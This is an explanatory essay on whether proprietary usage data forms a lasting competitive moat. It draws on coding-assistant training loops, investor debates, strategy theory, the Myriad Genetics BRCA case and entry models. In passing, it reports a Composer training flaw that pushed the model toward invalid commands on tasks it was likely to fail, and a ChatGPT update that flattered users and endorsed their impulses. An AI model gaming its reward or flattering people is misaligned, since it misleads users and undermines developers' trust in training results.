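# Can proprietary interaction data give a company a lasting competitive advantage?

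## What is a data moat, and how is it supposed to grow?

A data moat is a competitive advantage that a company gets from holding data its rivals lack. Investors use "moat" for any advantage that protects a firm's position or profits from rivals for years. Warren Buffett, the investor who did most to popularise the term, wrote in a 2007 letter that a moat a firm must continuously rebuild will eventually be no moat. Value Research's *Buffett's Commandments* reprints part of the letter.

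The most ambitious version of the data-moat claim concerns interaction data, meaning records of what users did with a product. In a search engine, these are queries and clicks. For its coding assistant Copilot, GitHub lists the suggestions that users accepted or modified, the prompts and code they sent, the code around the cursor, how they moved between files, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Much of the other data that companies hold, such as licensed databases, public records and price histories, has little to do with how people use the product.

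People expect a data moat to grow because the firm's own product generates the data. More customers produce more records, the firm uses the records to improve the product, and the better product attracts more customers. Investors call this a flywheel. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, in *Is knowledge power?* (2021), call it data-enabled learning and note that the principle is old. Firms used to survey customers or run focus groups and put the findings into the next version, which took months or years. Cloud software has cut the delay to hours in some products. One round of collecting data, using it to improve the product and releasing the result is called a refinement cycle.

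### One cycle in a coding assistant

Cursor is a code editor with AI models built in. Its Tab feature guesses the programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the feature on users' responses to these suggestions.

The cycle starts with logging. The Tab model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day, and the company can see which suggestions users accepted.

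Engineers then decide which records to keep. They exclude some for permission reasons. GitHub, for example, leaves out data from Copilot's business customers and anyone who has opted out. They exclude others for technical reasons, and a careless exclusion can spoil the training. Cursor also offers Composer, a model that carries out longer tasks by reading files and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Because failed tasks counted against the model but discarded ones did not, training pushed Composer towards issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team had to put those examples back and score them as failures.

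What remains is still only a log. Engineers have three main ways of turning it into a training signal.

Supervised fine-tuning takes a base model, a general model that has already learned from large amounts of text and code, and trains it further on examples of good answers. An accepted suggestion can serve as an example, and so can the corrected version the programmer left in the file. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar answers more likely. Rejections are harder to use this way because they mark an answer as wrong without providing a right one, unless the programmer then types it.

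A preference model, which engineers train separately, uses both to predict how people will respond to an output, such as which of two answers they will prefer or whether they will accept a suggestion. Its score can then stand in for a person's judgment. The simplest use is to decide whether to show an output at all. In their work on Tab, Jackson and his co-authors cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub Copilot computed such a score from eleven inputs, including the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The Cursor team's best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

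Reinforcement learning changes the suggesting model itself. Each output receives a reward, which is just a number, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. The reward may come from a preference model or directly from the logs, as it does for Tab. In the simplified case that Jackson and colleagues work through, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

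0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is above zero only when p is more than 25%. A suggestion with a 60% chance of being accepted earns 0.35 on average and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is below 25%. The company can set the threshold at t by making the rewards 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

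This kind of reinforcement learning is mathematically valid only for suggestions that the current model produced. After every update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version to users and collect new logs, which takes one and a half to two hours. A rival that bought Cursor's old logs could use them for fine-tuning or to train a preference model, but it would need its own users to run this loop.

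Before release, the firm tests the updated model on fixed sets of tasks, and often on a small group of users whose behaviour it compares with that of other users (an A/B test). Both checks can miss problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI released the update because the offline tests looked good and users in the A/B test liked it. The new model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company believes the problem came from several changes combined, including the ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. More interaction data improves a product only to the extent that the recorded behaviour reflects what is good for users.

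After release, the better product is supposed to win users, who generate more logs, completing the cycle. No training method guarantees this, because programmers have to notice the improvement and care enough about it to switch to the product or stay with it.

### Whose product gets better

One user's logs may improve a product for everyone or only for that user. Hagiu and Wright (2023) formally model competition between companies that learn from customer data in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*. They call the first kind of improvement across-user learning and the second within-user learning. If Cursor learns from millions of programmers that people usually reject a certain kind of completion, a new user benefits on the first day. If it learns one company's naming habits, only that company benefits.

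Within-user learning makes it harder for existing customers to leave, because a rival's product would have to learn about them from scratch, but it doesn't help win customers who have never used the product. Across-user learning does, and Hagiu and Wright think a firm is best defended when it has both. *Data is your only moat*, a recent essay on AI startups, warns that a product that is easy to adopt collects data fast but is also easy to displace, while one that is hard to adopt gathers knowledge of a single company that makes it very hard to replace.

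People often call across-user learning a "data network effect", which makes it sound stronger than it is. An ordinary network effect exists when users want to deal with each other. *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, by the venture investors Casado and Lauten (2019), uses the standard example of a telephone, which is worth little if it reaches only five people. Users of a coding assistant don't deal with each other, and they benefit from other users only when a company collects the records and trains on them.

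Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, draw several consequences from this. An entrant with few users can make up for it by buying data or writing a better algorithm, whereas a telephone network with few subscribers can make up for it only by adding more. The benefit of extra users may also run out early, and a handful of large hospitals or law firms can sometimes supply all the data a product needs. Expectations matter less too. People who buy a games console care which console their friends will buy next year, but few people choose software by forecasting how much data it will have collected by then, so an entrant with a good product today has a better chance. Finally, the firm has to keep gathering and cleaning data and training its models. Hagiu and Wright recall Scott Cook, co-founder of the software company Intuit, saying that products with ordinary network effects get better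 "while I sleep". Data improves a product only while engineers keep working on it, which makes a data advantage uncomfortably close to the constantly rebuilt moat that Buffett dismissed.

### Three claims in one

When a founder tells investors that usage data is the company's moat, the statement contains three separate claims:

1. The data improves the product, in a way that customers value.
2. Rivals cannot obtain an equivalent at reasonable cost and speed. This property is irreproducibility.
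3. The gap between the incumbent, which has the data, and the entrant, which does not, widens with each refinement cycle.

Each can fail while the others hold, as the cases in Hagiu and Wright show. A smart television can record everything its owner watches, but buyers choose televisions for picture quality and size, so better recommendations win few sales. VAAK, a Tokyo start-up, used 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage to train software to spot shoplifters. The data was clearly useful to the product, but other start-ups can get similar footage fairly easily. Nest's smart thermostats learned a household's preferences after little use, but a competitor's thermostat can do the same, so Nest's lead stopped growing. It now faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell. Even data that no rival can obtain may give little protection if it leads to visible features, because a rival can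 copy the features without the data.

The claim that the lead widens is the strongest, and a moat does not strictly require it, since a lead that stays the same size for ten years is also a moat. But the flywheel image implies widening, and there is a simple reason to doubt it. In *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*, Andrew Ng, who runs the venture studio AI Fund, gives the example of speech recognition, where people reach about 95% accuracy. A competitor can move from 90 to 91% far more easily than the leader can move from 94 to 95%, so when each firm completes one more cycle, the gap shrinks. Ng's counterexample is web search, where rare queries make up a large share of the total, so more clicks keep helping for a long time.

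### The investors' debate, 2019 to 2026

Most of the people who argue publicly about data moats have money at stake. Venture firms hold shares in the start-ups whose prospects they discuss, and consultancies sell advice on how to build data moats. Their views have also changed over the years.

Casado and Lauten work at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture firm that had, as they admit, talked up data network effects at length. In 2019 they questioned whether there was any practical evidence of such effects among start-ups that sell to businesses. Their main argument was that economies of scale ordinarily make each unit cheaper as a firm grows, but the next useful data record tends to cost more to find and to add less, because it increasingly overlaps with what the firm already has. They relied on a study of a customer-support chatbot by Arun Chaganty of the start-up Eloquent Labs. The first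 20% of the effort covered about 20% of use cases, and coverage flattened out near 40%, because customers ask many of the remaining questions only once. The 40% figure comes from one task and is now out of date, since a current language model can recognise an oddly worded question about a late parcel without ever having logged one like it. But an entrant can use such a model as readily as an incumbent, so their doubts about data network effects have held up better than the figure.

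In October 2020 the firm repeated that data can contribute to a defence but is "not a magical moat" (a16z, 2020). Earlier that year, Hagiu and Wright's *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, in Harvard Business Review, argued that the belief that customer data gives an unbeatable edge is wrong "more often than not". Hagiu and Wright are academics with less at stake than an investor, though Wright is also an associate of the economics consultancy Oxera. They accept that data can support a strong position if its value to customers is high and lasting, if it is proprietary and has few substitutes, and if rivals cannot easily copy the resulting improvements.

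Generative AI revived the optimists' case. Tunguz, who invests through Theory Ventures, argued in *Usage as the Moat in AI* (2023) that capital and technical skill gave an advantage for the moment but that in the long term "usage will be the enduring moat". His one piece of research evidence is an experiment in which an AI agent raised its accuracy from 75% to 97% by correcting itself over twelve tries, with a second model commenting on its mistakes. The experiment involved no customers, so it provides little evidence on whether a firm with more users pulls ahead.

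Greylock, another venture firm, was equally hopeful that year. In *The New Moats* (2017, revised in 2023), its partner Jerry Chen wrote that user data, feedback loops and reinforcement learning from human feedback compound over time and deepen the moat. But he concluded that the new moats are the old ones, such as workflow, brand and scale. In a column at the end of 2023, Greylock reported a "broad consensus" that a proprietary pool of data can give an AI software business an advantage. It advised founders, who seldom own such data at the start, to look for ways to keep the rights to the data their models train on. The column quotes the founder of Snorkel in support and presents Abnormal Security, an email-security company, as the model to follow. Greylock discloses at the end that it has invested in both companies.

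Sequoia Capital, a rival of both firms, took the opposite view in the same year. It had predicted in 2022 that the best generative AI companies would build a lasting advantage through a data flywheel. Sequoia's *Generative AI's Act Two* lists that prediction among the things the firm got wrong, under the heading "The moats are in the customers, not the data". Sequoia reasoned that the next generation of general models might wipe out any lead a start-up had gained from its own data, and that workflows and networks of users looked more durable. The retraction deserves some weight because Sequoia also invests in AI start-ups, and the flywheel story would have made them look stronger.

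By October 2025 a16z sounded more favourable. In *Fruits of the Walled Garden*, Andrusko and Rampell (2025) told founders to seek out exclusive data and called the result "nearly impossible to replicate". They praised vLex, which spent years acquiring and digitising Spanish legal records, and OpenEvidence, which licenses medical literature. This largely fits a16z's earlier position, because Casado and Lauten had already exempted firms with scarce proprietary sources, such as the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian, and neither of the 2025 examples rests on usage logs. The essay supports the claim that data a company buys or assembles can be hard to replicate, but it gives no evidence that a lead widens as customers use the product. It ends by inviting founders of new walled gardens to get in touch.

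The disagreement continued in 2026. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026), the antitrust lawyer Alden Abbott argued that data can be valuable to a firm without being indispensable to its rivals, who can license other data, generate it or fine-tune an open model. He was arguing against regulation, and a firm could have a real commercial lead that falls short of the legal barrier he has in mind. *From AI table stakes to AI advantage*, by the McKinsey consultants Diedrich, Williams and colleagues (2026), took the optimistic side, telling chief executives that every AI interaction in a well-designed system yields labelled data that feeds back into the model. Their example is Amazon, which uses its records of searches and purchases to target advertising. Its advertising business brought in $68 billion in 2025, but that total does not show how much came from the data. Amazon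 also has a marketplace that attracts sellers because the buyers are there, and a warehouse network that the consultants count as a separate moat. Hagiu and Wright had already named Amazon among the companies whose network effects people mistake for the power of data.

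## Why might data protect a firm when its patents do not?

Founders who rank data above other kinds of protection are relying on competitors being unable to reproduce it. A patent gives its owner about twenty years of exclusive rights, but the owner must publish how the invention works, so competitors can study it long before the patent expires. A firm with more capital than its rivals loses that advantage when investors back one of them, and a licensing rule that shuts out newcomers lasts until a legislature repeals it. Ten years of records of how customers used a product look harder to match, because a newcomer would have to win the customers and then serve them for years.

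Management scholars worked out a general version of this argument in the 1980s, with reputations, dealer networks and research know-how in mind.

### Assets that a firm has to build

Jay Barney argued in 1986 that a firm can rarely profit from a resource its competitors could also have bought. If the bidders agree on what the resource will earn, they push its price up to that amount, leaving the winner no profit. Only a firm that knows more than the other bidders, or has better luck, makes a profit. The same argument applies to a database on sale to every company in an industry.

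Barney later proposed four tests of whether a resource can sustain an advantage, in *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (1991). As Lockett (2009) summarizes them in *development of the resource based view of the firm*, the resource must be valuable and rare, and rivals must be unable to imitate it or find a substitute. For data, the value test corresponds to the claim that the data improves the product, and the other three tests together make up irreproducibility. None of the tests requires the advantage to grow.

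In response to Barney (1986), Dierickx and Cool argued in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989) that many assets have no market. A business school known for its teaching cannot buy a reputation for research, and a manufacturer cannot buy its dealers' loyalty. Each has to build the asset through years of consistent conduct. They compare such an asset to water in a bathtub. The firm can open the tap wider at any time, but the level rises only as water runs in, and some leaks out through a hole. For a company that learns from usage, this week's logs are the inflow and everything it has learned so far is the level. A rival with enough money may match the inflow within months, but it needs much longer to match the level.

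Interaction data fits this theory less well than loyalty does, because a company can sell its logs but a manufacturer cannot sell its dealers' loyalty. Credit bureaus, for example, are in the business of selling records. Usage logs go unsold mainly because their owners refuse to sell them or because the terms that users accepted forbid it.

Barney also replied in a comment printed after the article, *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1989), that building an asset costs money, and that this cost must be weighed against what the asset earns. If five companies each give away a coding assistant to collect logs, together they may spend more than the logs will ever bring in. Dierickx and Cool accept the point in a footnote and say their theory explains how an advantage lasts, not how to gain one. The best-placed firm is one whose customers pay for the product anyway, so the data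 costs it little extra.

### Five conditions, applied to data

Dierickx and Cool name five properties of the way an asset is built up that affect how easily a rival can imitate it. They warn that many assets lack these properties, so the data in question needs to be checked for each one.

Time compression diseconomies exist when doing the same work in less time gives a worse result. Dierickx and Cool illustrate them with a British lord who credits his lawn to good soil, good seed and five centuries of daily watering. In research, two years of steady spending add more know-how than one year at double the rate. Data behaves like this when a record takes calendar time to form. A shop that wants to forecast its December sales needs several Decembers. Bajari and colleagues found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it (cited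 in Jones and Tonetti, 2019, *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*). Having more products in the same category helped little, so an entrant could not make up for a short history by tracking more items. Clicks and accepted suggestions mostly don't have this limit, because a firm with more users collects them faster. A coding assistant with ten times as many users as its rival gathers the rival's yearly total in about five weeks, so scale protects its owner much more than time does.

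Asset mass efficiencies exist when having a large stock makes it easier to add more. A firm with many past customers wins new ones by word of mouth, and a laboratory that already knows a lot is more likely to make the next breakthrough. The flywheel is a claim that data has this property. Getting started can be especially hard where a firm needs a critical mass, as a carmaker does when it sets up dealers in a new region. An entrant with a hundredth of Cursor's traffic would take a hundred times as long to collect the fresh logs for each Tab update. But this property affects only how fast records arrive, and each additional record may still be worth less than the one before, as Chaganty found with the customer-support chatbot.

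Sometimes the growth of one asset depends on another, which Dierickx and Cool call interconnectedness. Manufacturers get many ideas for new products from customers' requests, so a firm without a service network finds it harder to build technical know-how. Amazon's purchase records likewise depend on its marketplace and warehouses, so a rival that copied every method Amazon uses to learn from purchases would still lack the records.

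Asset erosion is the loss of an asset's value over time. Know-how becomes obsolete, consumers forget brands, and last year's search logs contain no queries about this week's news. Fast erosion helps entrants, because firms with large stocks also have to keep replenishing them. Dierickx and Cool add that a leader can still stay ahead if it replenishes its stock at lower cost, which it may do when a large stock makes additions easier.

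Causal ambiguity means that nobody, including the owner, can fully explain what produced an asset, so rivals do not know what to copy. Dierickx and Cool compare drug research to playing a row of slot machines, with each firm's know-how setting its odds. Training on usage data is partly like this. Cursor's engineers had to try dropping failed commands from the training data to learn that it made Composer worse, and OpenAI could say only that a combination of changes had probably made a ChatGPT update flatter users. A competitor that acquired the logs without that experience would repeat some of the mistakes. Because of the same ambiguity, the owner also cannot be sure of repeating its own successes.

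A rival that cannot imitate an asset may still find a substitute for it. Xerox had an extensive service network for its copiers. Canon designed copiers that needed little servicing, which made Xerox's network much less valuable to customers.

### Nobody can relive the years, but anyone can copy the file

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time. Data is nonrival, so many firms can use the same data at once. Jones and Tonetti (2020) give location histories, medical records and driving data as examples. Nonrivalry is the main theoretical difficulty with the idea that data gives a firm a lasting advantage. A competitor cannot repeat the ten years a firm spent gathering its records, but it could get the results in an afternoon by obtaining a copy.

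The working-paper version contains a small model that shows how much is at stake. In it, carmakers train self-driving software on data from driving. The data that one firm can use is

D = αxY + (1 − α)x̃NY

Y is the amount of data each firm's cars generate, and N is the number of other firms. The firm may use a share x of its own data and a share x̃ of each other firm's data. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm's own data matters relative to data from others. The firm's output is its labour multiplied by D raised to the power η, where η measures how useful data is.

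Suppose there are ten firms, and a firm's own data and other firms' data count equally, so α is one half. A firm that can use only its own data has 0.5Y. If all ten share everything, each has 0.5Y + 4.5Y = 5Y, ten times as much. More output means more driving and so more data, which raises output again. In total, output is multiplied by 10 to the power η/(1 − η). With η at 0.1, every firm produces about 29% more with the same labour, and each still has its own data.

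Jones and Tonetti wrote their model to ask who should own data, and they worry that firms will waste it by hoarding. A firm that sells its data helps competitors who may replace it, so it may prefer to keep the data to itself. An investor can infer from the same model that hoarding may protect the firm, because the more a rival would gain from the data, the more the owner stands to lose by selling it.

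A company can often keep its data to itself. Jones and Tonetti define an idea as a set of instructions for making something, and data as an input. They note that engineers carry ideas with them when they change jobs, whereas a company can encrypt a large dataset and monitor access to it. Carmakers all know about machine learning, for example, but each keeps its driving data private. Data is nonrival, meaning that many firms could use it at once, but this doesn't rule out a data moat. The protection comes from secrecy, while years of accumulation make the data valuable enough to keep secret.

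Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The protection has no fixed expiry date. However, while a patent holder can stop someone who came up with the same invention independently, the owner of a trade secret can act against a thief but not against a competitor that collects the same facts from its own customers or works them out from the product. The protection also ends permanently once the information is widely known.

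### Patents that produce data

A firm can make up for this weakness if it holds a patent while it collects the data. *Data-Generating Patents* (Simon and Sichelman, 2017) defines its title term as patents on inventions designed to produce data about something other than the invention. Complaints about a wheelbarrow help its maker improve wheelbarrows, whereas a genetic test produces data about patients and a search engine produces data about what people want. The owner can use such data in other markets, such as advertising.

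While the patent is in force, competitors may not use the invention, so they cannot collect their own records of its use. When the patent expires or a court strikes it down, trade-secret law still protects the owner's records, so the owner keeps its head start. Lawyers had mostly described patents and trade secrets as alternatives, because an inventor must either publish an invention or hide it. Here the owner can have both, with a patent on the invention and trade-secret protection for the records.

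Simon and Sichelman's two main cases are Google and Myriad Genetics, and the Google case is much weaker. Google filed for a patent on PageRank, its method of ranking web pages, in 1998 and received it in 2001. The law professor Dan Burk had argued that a search engine accumulates data because people use it, regardless of its patents. Simon and Sichelman concede that patents are not the main source of Google's data today, but reply that a patent may matter a great deal when a search engine is new and has no users. That is possible, but the PageRank patent never stopped other companies from running search engines and logging their users' queries, whereas Myriad's patents did stop other American laboratories from selling its test.

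### Myriad Genetics and the BRCA genes

Myriad, a company in Salt Lake City, is an unusually good test of the argument because a court struck down its central patents on a known date without affecting its data.

BRCA1 and BRCA2 are genes that help cells repair damaged DNA. People who inherit a harmful variant of either have a 40 to 80% lifetime risk of breast cancer and an 11 to 40% risk of ovarian cancer (*Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories*). Myriad's scientists helped discover both genes in the mid-1990s, and the company patented them. In 1997 it enforced its patents against the company Oncormed and the University of Pennsylvania. From then until June 2013, Myriad was effectively the only commercial provider of BRCA1 and BRCA2 tests in the United States (Bollinger, Sanka and colleagues, 2019, *BRCA1/2 Variant Data-Sharing Practices*).

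The laboratory reads the patient's two genes and compares them with the usual sequence. Most results are easy to interpret. But some patients have a rare change whose effect nobody knows, which the laboratory has to report as a "variant of uncertain significance". These patients still do not know whether to consider preventive surgery. Such variants are long-tail cases, meaning that there are thousands of them and each is rare. Laboratories learn what one does largely by finding more people who carry it.

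*The next controversy in genetic testing* (Cook-Deegan, Conley and colleagues, 2012) describes how Myriad learned from the patients it tested. When it found an uncertain variant, it offered free tests to the patient's relatives and supplied a model letter for the patient to send them. It recorded the clinical outcomes in the family and, once it had enough evidence, reclassified the variant as harmful or harmless. The next patient with that variant then got a definite answer. Search engines are supposed to improve in the same way, using some users' clicks to give better results to others. Myriad tested 1.45 million people between 2006 and 2016 and issued 59,955 amended reports, according to The Cancer Letter's *Myriad's Variant Reclassification Study published in JAMA*. That is about four for every hundred people tested.

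Most of Dierickx and Cool's conditions favoured the company. A laboratory could not speed up the follow-up by spending more, because relatives stay healthy or fall ill over years. More patients brought in more families. The follow-up also depended on a network of doctors who ordered the tests and on payment agreements with 2,500 insurers and other payers. The data lost value slowly, because the effect of a gene variant does not go out of date the way a search query does.

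Myriad was the largest contributor to the Breast Cancer Information Core, a public database at a US government research institute, until its last major deposit in November 2004. Myriad officials told Cook-Deegan that the company first stopped sharing because of incompatible data formats, and that after 2005 it deliberately kept the data as a trade secret. The most extensive analysis published afterwards covered 1,433 uncertain variants but gave the sequences of only the 118 it settled. Other laboratories could not consult Myriad's database, although Myriad could still consult the public ones.

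### How large was the gap?

In 2012 Myriad told the US Patent and Trademark Office that 3% of its tests ended in an uncertain result, while the rate at most European laboratories was 20%. Simon and Sichelman repeat these figures, as does the science journalist Sharon Levy in *Our Shared Code* (2013). But Cook-Deegan and colleagues traced them to Myriad's own submission, which cites a market research report. *Commercial Opportunities and Ethical Pitfalls in Personalized Medicine* (2013) gives a rate of 7 to 15% for high-risk women but doesn't compare laboratories. Myriad very probably did leave fewer patients in doubt, since it had far more cases than anyone else, but it also had an interest in making the difference look large.

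On 13 June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a naturally occurring stretch of DNA is not patentable merely because someone has isolated it. Several laboratories began offering BRCA tests or announced that they would. Myriad sued a number of competitors over patents that had survived the ruling (*Myriad After Myriad*, 2014), but these efforts failed in court (Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues, *Sorry you asked*, 2024). Meanwhile, as it expanded in Europe, the company told its audience there that it would rely less on patents and more on its database.

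Some well-informed critics thought Myriad's plan would work, at least for a time. Cook-Deegan's group wrote in 2012 that the database gave Myriad "indefinite exclusivity independent of patent protection", although they also expected public databases to erode its value eventually. Simon and Sichelman were more pessimistic in 2017, judging that even the pooled data of all Myriad's competitors would not appear to be a viable alternative.

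### The competitors pool their data

By then the pooling was well under way, partly through patients and their doctors. Each report Myriad sold included its interpretation of that patient's variants, and the Sharing Clinical Reports Project asked people to send those reports to a public database. Levy describes the project as an attempt to rebuild Myriad's database by crowdsourcing. Myriad could keep the database itself secret, but it had to disclose individual interpretations to the customers who bought them. Some patients also took legal action to get their own test data. *Myriad take two* (Guerrini, McGuire and Majumder, 2017) presents that dispute as a conflict between personal access to health data and trade secrecy.

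The larger effort was ClinVar, an open database of variants in all genes that the US National Library of Medicine established in 2013. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health then built the BRCA Exchange, which gathers evidence on variants of BRCA1 and BRCA2. The exchange listed more than 66,000 variants by May 2021, according to *Challenges to Building a Gene Variant Commons to Assess Hereditary Cancer Risk*.

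In late 2017, Bollinger and colleagues interviewed staff at eight American laboratories, of nineteen they had invited. All eight were sending BRCA variants to ClinVar, most of them since shortly after it opened. Some submitted every variant they saw, and others only those they had interpreted. Laboratories that agreed to be interviewed may share more readily than those that declined. Interviewees cited a clinical duty to share and pressure from colleagues, and one said that laboratories did not want to be seen as not sharing. They also preferred databases that showed how each classification had been reached. Secrecy was a commercial disadvantage for Myriad, since doctors and insurers had to take its classifications on trust. A few interviewees expected ClinVar's BRCA data to rival or surpass Myriad's soon.

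Bollinger and colleagues put the rate of uncertain results at about 5% for people of North European ancestry, and higher for other groups. Compared with Myriad's claimed 3%, that would be a gap of two percentage points, down from the seventeen the company once claimed. The comparison is rough because the 20% behind the earlier gap was for European laboratories in about 2012, while the 5% is for clinical testing in general and covers only the best-studied population. Still, the gap has almost certainly narrowed. In late 2013, researchers checked variants from Myriad's patients against five public databases, and *Comparison of locus-specific databases for BRCA1 and BRCA2 variants* reports disagreements both within and between them. The 2017 study of consistency among clinical laboratories found that disagreements serious enough to affect a patient's care were infrequent.

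Nonrivalry helps explain why the gap closed as it did. Each laboratory gave up exclusive use of its own small stock of data and gained the use of everyone's, as in the full-sharing case of Jones and Tonetti's equation. Laboratories also avoided some of the wait for data by following different families at the same time, because two carriers in two cities are as informative as two that one firm finds a year apart. Myriad could read ClinVar too, so the pool never put it behind the other laboratories, but it did reduce the number of variants that only Myriad could interpret.

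Even Myriad's own collection had large gaps. A poster by Myriad Genetics (2022) examined 212 variants, in BRCA and other cancer genes, that other laboratories had reported as uncertain to one surgeon between 2013 and 2021. Myriad had to leave out 42 of them, about one in five, because it had never seen them in a patient. It had the largest collection in the field, built over more than two decades from well over a million patients. The example comes from a single practice, but it suggests that many variants are so rare that even a collection of that size will miss them.

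### What else changed

The public databases were only one reason that Myriad lost its special position. Cook-Deegan and colleagues (2024) stress how much else happened at about the same time as the ruling. The cost of sequencing DNA fell 10,000-fold, insurers changed how they paid for genetic tests, and laboratories moved from testing one or two genes at a time to panels that test many at once. Between January 2014 and March 2018, the number of panels that covered BRCA and at least one other gene grew more than tenfold. The ruling made this growth possible because laboratories no longer had to leave out patented genes.

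The panels also changed the value of the data. Myriad's patents had given it a long head start in two genes, but customers now wanted a test that covered dozens. This was closer to what Canon did to Xerox than to an imitation of the database. ClinVar opened in the same year as the ruling, so nobody can say how much of the change came from shared data, cheaper sequencing or the end of the patents. Cook-Deegan, an author of three of the main accounts of the case, is also not a neutral observer. He has long criticized Myriad's secrecy, although in 2012 he expected the database's advantage to last longer than it did.

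Myriad survived the loss of its monopoly and eventually gave up much of its secrecy. 360Dx reported the change in *Myriad Genetics to Submit Hereditary Cancer Risk Variants to ClinVar in 2023*, about eighteen years after the company stopped sharing data. In its 2022 environmental and social report, Myriad listed its work with ClinVar as a contribution to research and patient care. In December 2023 the company opened a registry of results from more than a million patients, free for research use (Myriad Genetics, 2023). It still advertises its skill at classifying variants, for instance in *Myriad's Multidisciplinary Approach and Consistent Investment in Variant Classification*, a white paper by Mundt, McGreevy and colleagues.

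Myriad's sales did not visibly suffer from the change of policy. In its results for the third quarter of 2023, republished by 1stOncology, the company reported adjusted revenue growth of 14% over the year before and said it was still gaining share in hereditary cancer testing. This is the company's own account of one quarter, but it fits what Cook-Deegan and colleagues had expected eleven years earlier: that Myriad's efficient laboratory, network of doctors, contracts with insurers, known brand and trained sales force would outlast any change in its patents or data policy.

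## When does theory predict that the lead grows, and when does it close?

Myriad's competitors closed much of the gap by pooling what each had learned from its own patients. Most entrants have no such pool to join, so they have to win customers before they can learn from them. But customers prefer the incumbent's product because it has already been improved with data from existing customers. Economists' models of this contest predict outcomes ranging from permanent monopoly to two firms sharing the market equally, mostly because the models make different assumptions.

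### Who pays for the entrant's lessons

Hagiu and Wright consider an incumbent and an entrant that have the same costs and set prices in each of infinitely many periods. Each customer buys one unit per period from whichever firm offers the better deal. All customers agree on what each product is worth, so one firm serves the whole market each period.

A product is worth s + f(N) to a customer. The standalone value s is its worth without any learning. The learning curve f(N) is the value that learning adds after the firm has served the market for N periods, and it rises up to a ceiling. A firm learns only in periods when it makes sales.

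Either firm may sell below cost, because today's customers supply the data for tomorrow's product. Hagiu and Wright work out how far each will go by starting from the point where neither has anything left to learn and reasoning backwards. The entrant wins the market, now and in every later period, if and only if

s_E − s_I ≥ Δ, where Δ = (1 − δ)(g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …)

The left side is the entrant's standalone value minus the incumbent's. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures patience, so at 0.9 a dollar of profit next period is worth 90 cents today. The incumbent's lead in learning today is g₀. The next term, g₁, is the lead of an incumbent that has served the market for one more period over an entrant that has done the same, and later terms follow the same pattern. Only one of these futures can happen, but each firm considers its own when it decides how much money to lose today.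 Multiplying the sum by 1 − δ makes Δ a weighted average of the incumbent's lead over all future periods, with the near ones counting most.

Some made-up numbers, which are not Hagiu and Wright's, show how Δ behaves. Suppose learning adds 10 per period up to a ceiling of 30. The incumbent has reached 30 and the entrant is at 0. If the entrant served the market, the gap would shrink from 30 to 20 to 10 to nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9,

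Δ = 0.1 × (30 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.81 × 10) = 5.6

An entrant whose standalone product is better by 6 therefore wins, although on the first day its product is worth 24 less to customers than the incumbent's. The incumbent will cut its price to cost but no further, since selling at a loss would only postpone its defeat. The entrant must sell at 24 below cost in the first period, 14 below in the second and 4 below in the third. From the fourth period on, it earns 6 per customer. In today's money, the losses total 39.8 and the later profits 43.7, so entry is slightly profitable.

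The same lead of 30 protects the incumbent very differently under other conditions:

| How the products learn | Discount factor | Advantage in standalone value that the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per period, up to 30 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 10 per period, up to 30 | 0.5 | 21.3 |
| 1 per period, up to 30 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| 10 per period, but the entrant can reach 40 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Any of these, with both prices fixed at zero | any | 30 |

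With a discount factor of 0.5, investors want to double their money every period. They will not fund three periods of losses for a modest profit afterwards, so the entrant needs a much better product. A long learning curve deters even patient investors almost as much. If learning adds only 1 per period, an entrant with an advantage of 6 would sell at a loss for 24 periods and lose a total of 300 per customer before its first profit.

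In the fourth row the entrant has a better algorithm and can eventually get more out of the data. It wins with no data, even if its standalone product is slightly worse. Hagiu and Wright prove that Δ falls below zero whenever the entrant's ceiling is higher and both firms are patient enough. At a discount factor of 0.5 the same entrant would still need an advantage of 20.6.

Free products are the hardest case for an entrant. If both prices are zero and neither company can pay customers to use its product, customers pick whichever product is better today, so the entrant has to make up the whole 30 at once. Patience and the speed of learning no longer matter. Free search engines are roughly in this position, although a rich entrant could pay people to use its product.

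The incumbent has 30 units of accumulated learning in every row, but the advantage an entrant needs ranges from below zero to 30. The amount of data an incumbent holds is therefore a poor guide to how long its lead will last. The length of the learning curve matters more, as does whether someone can and will fund an entrant while it learns.

When firms are free to set prices, the firm whose product creates more value over the long run wins. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2017), in *How Efficient is Dynamic Competition?*, also conclude that society loses little when firms use low prices as an investment, such as selling at a loss in order to learn. If prices are fixed at zero, however, a worse product can hold the market indefinitely.

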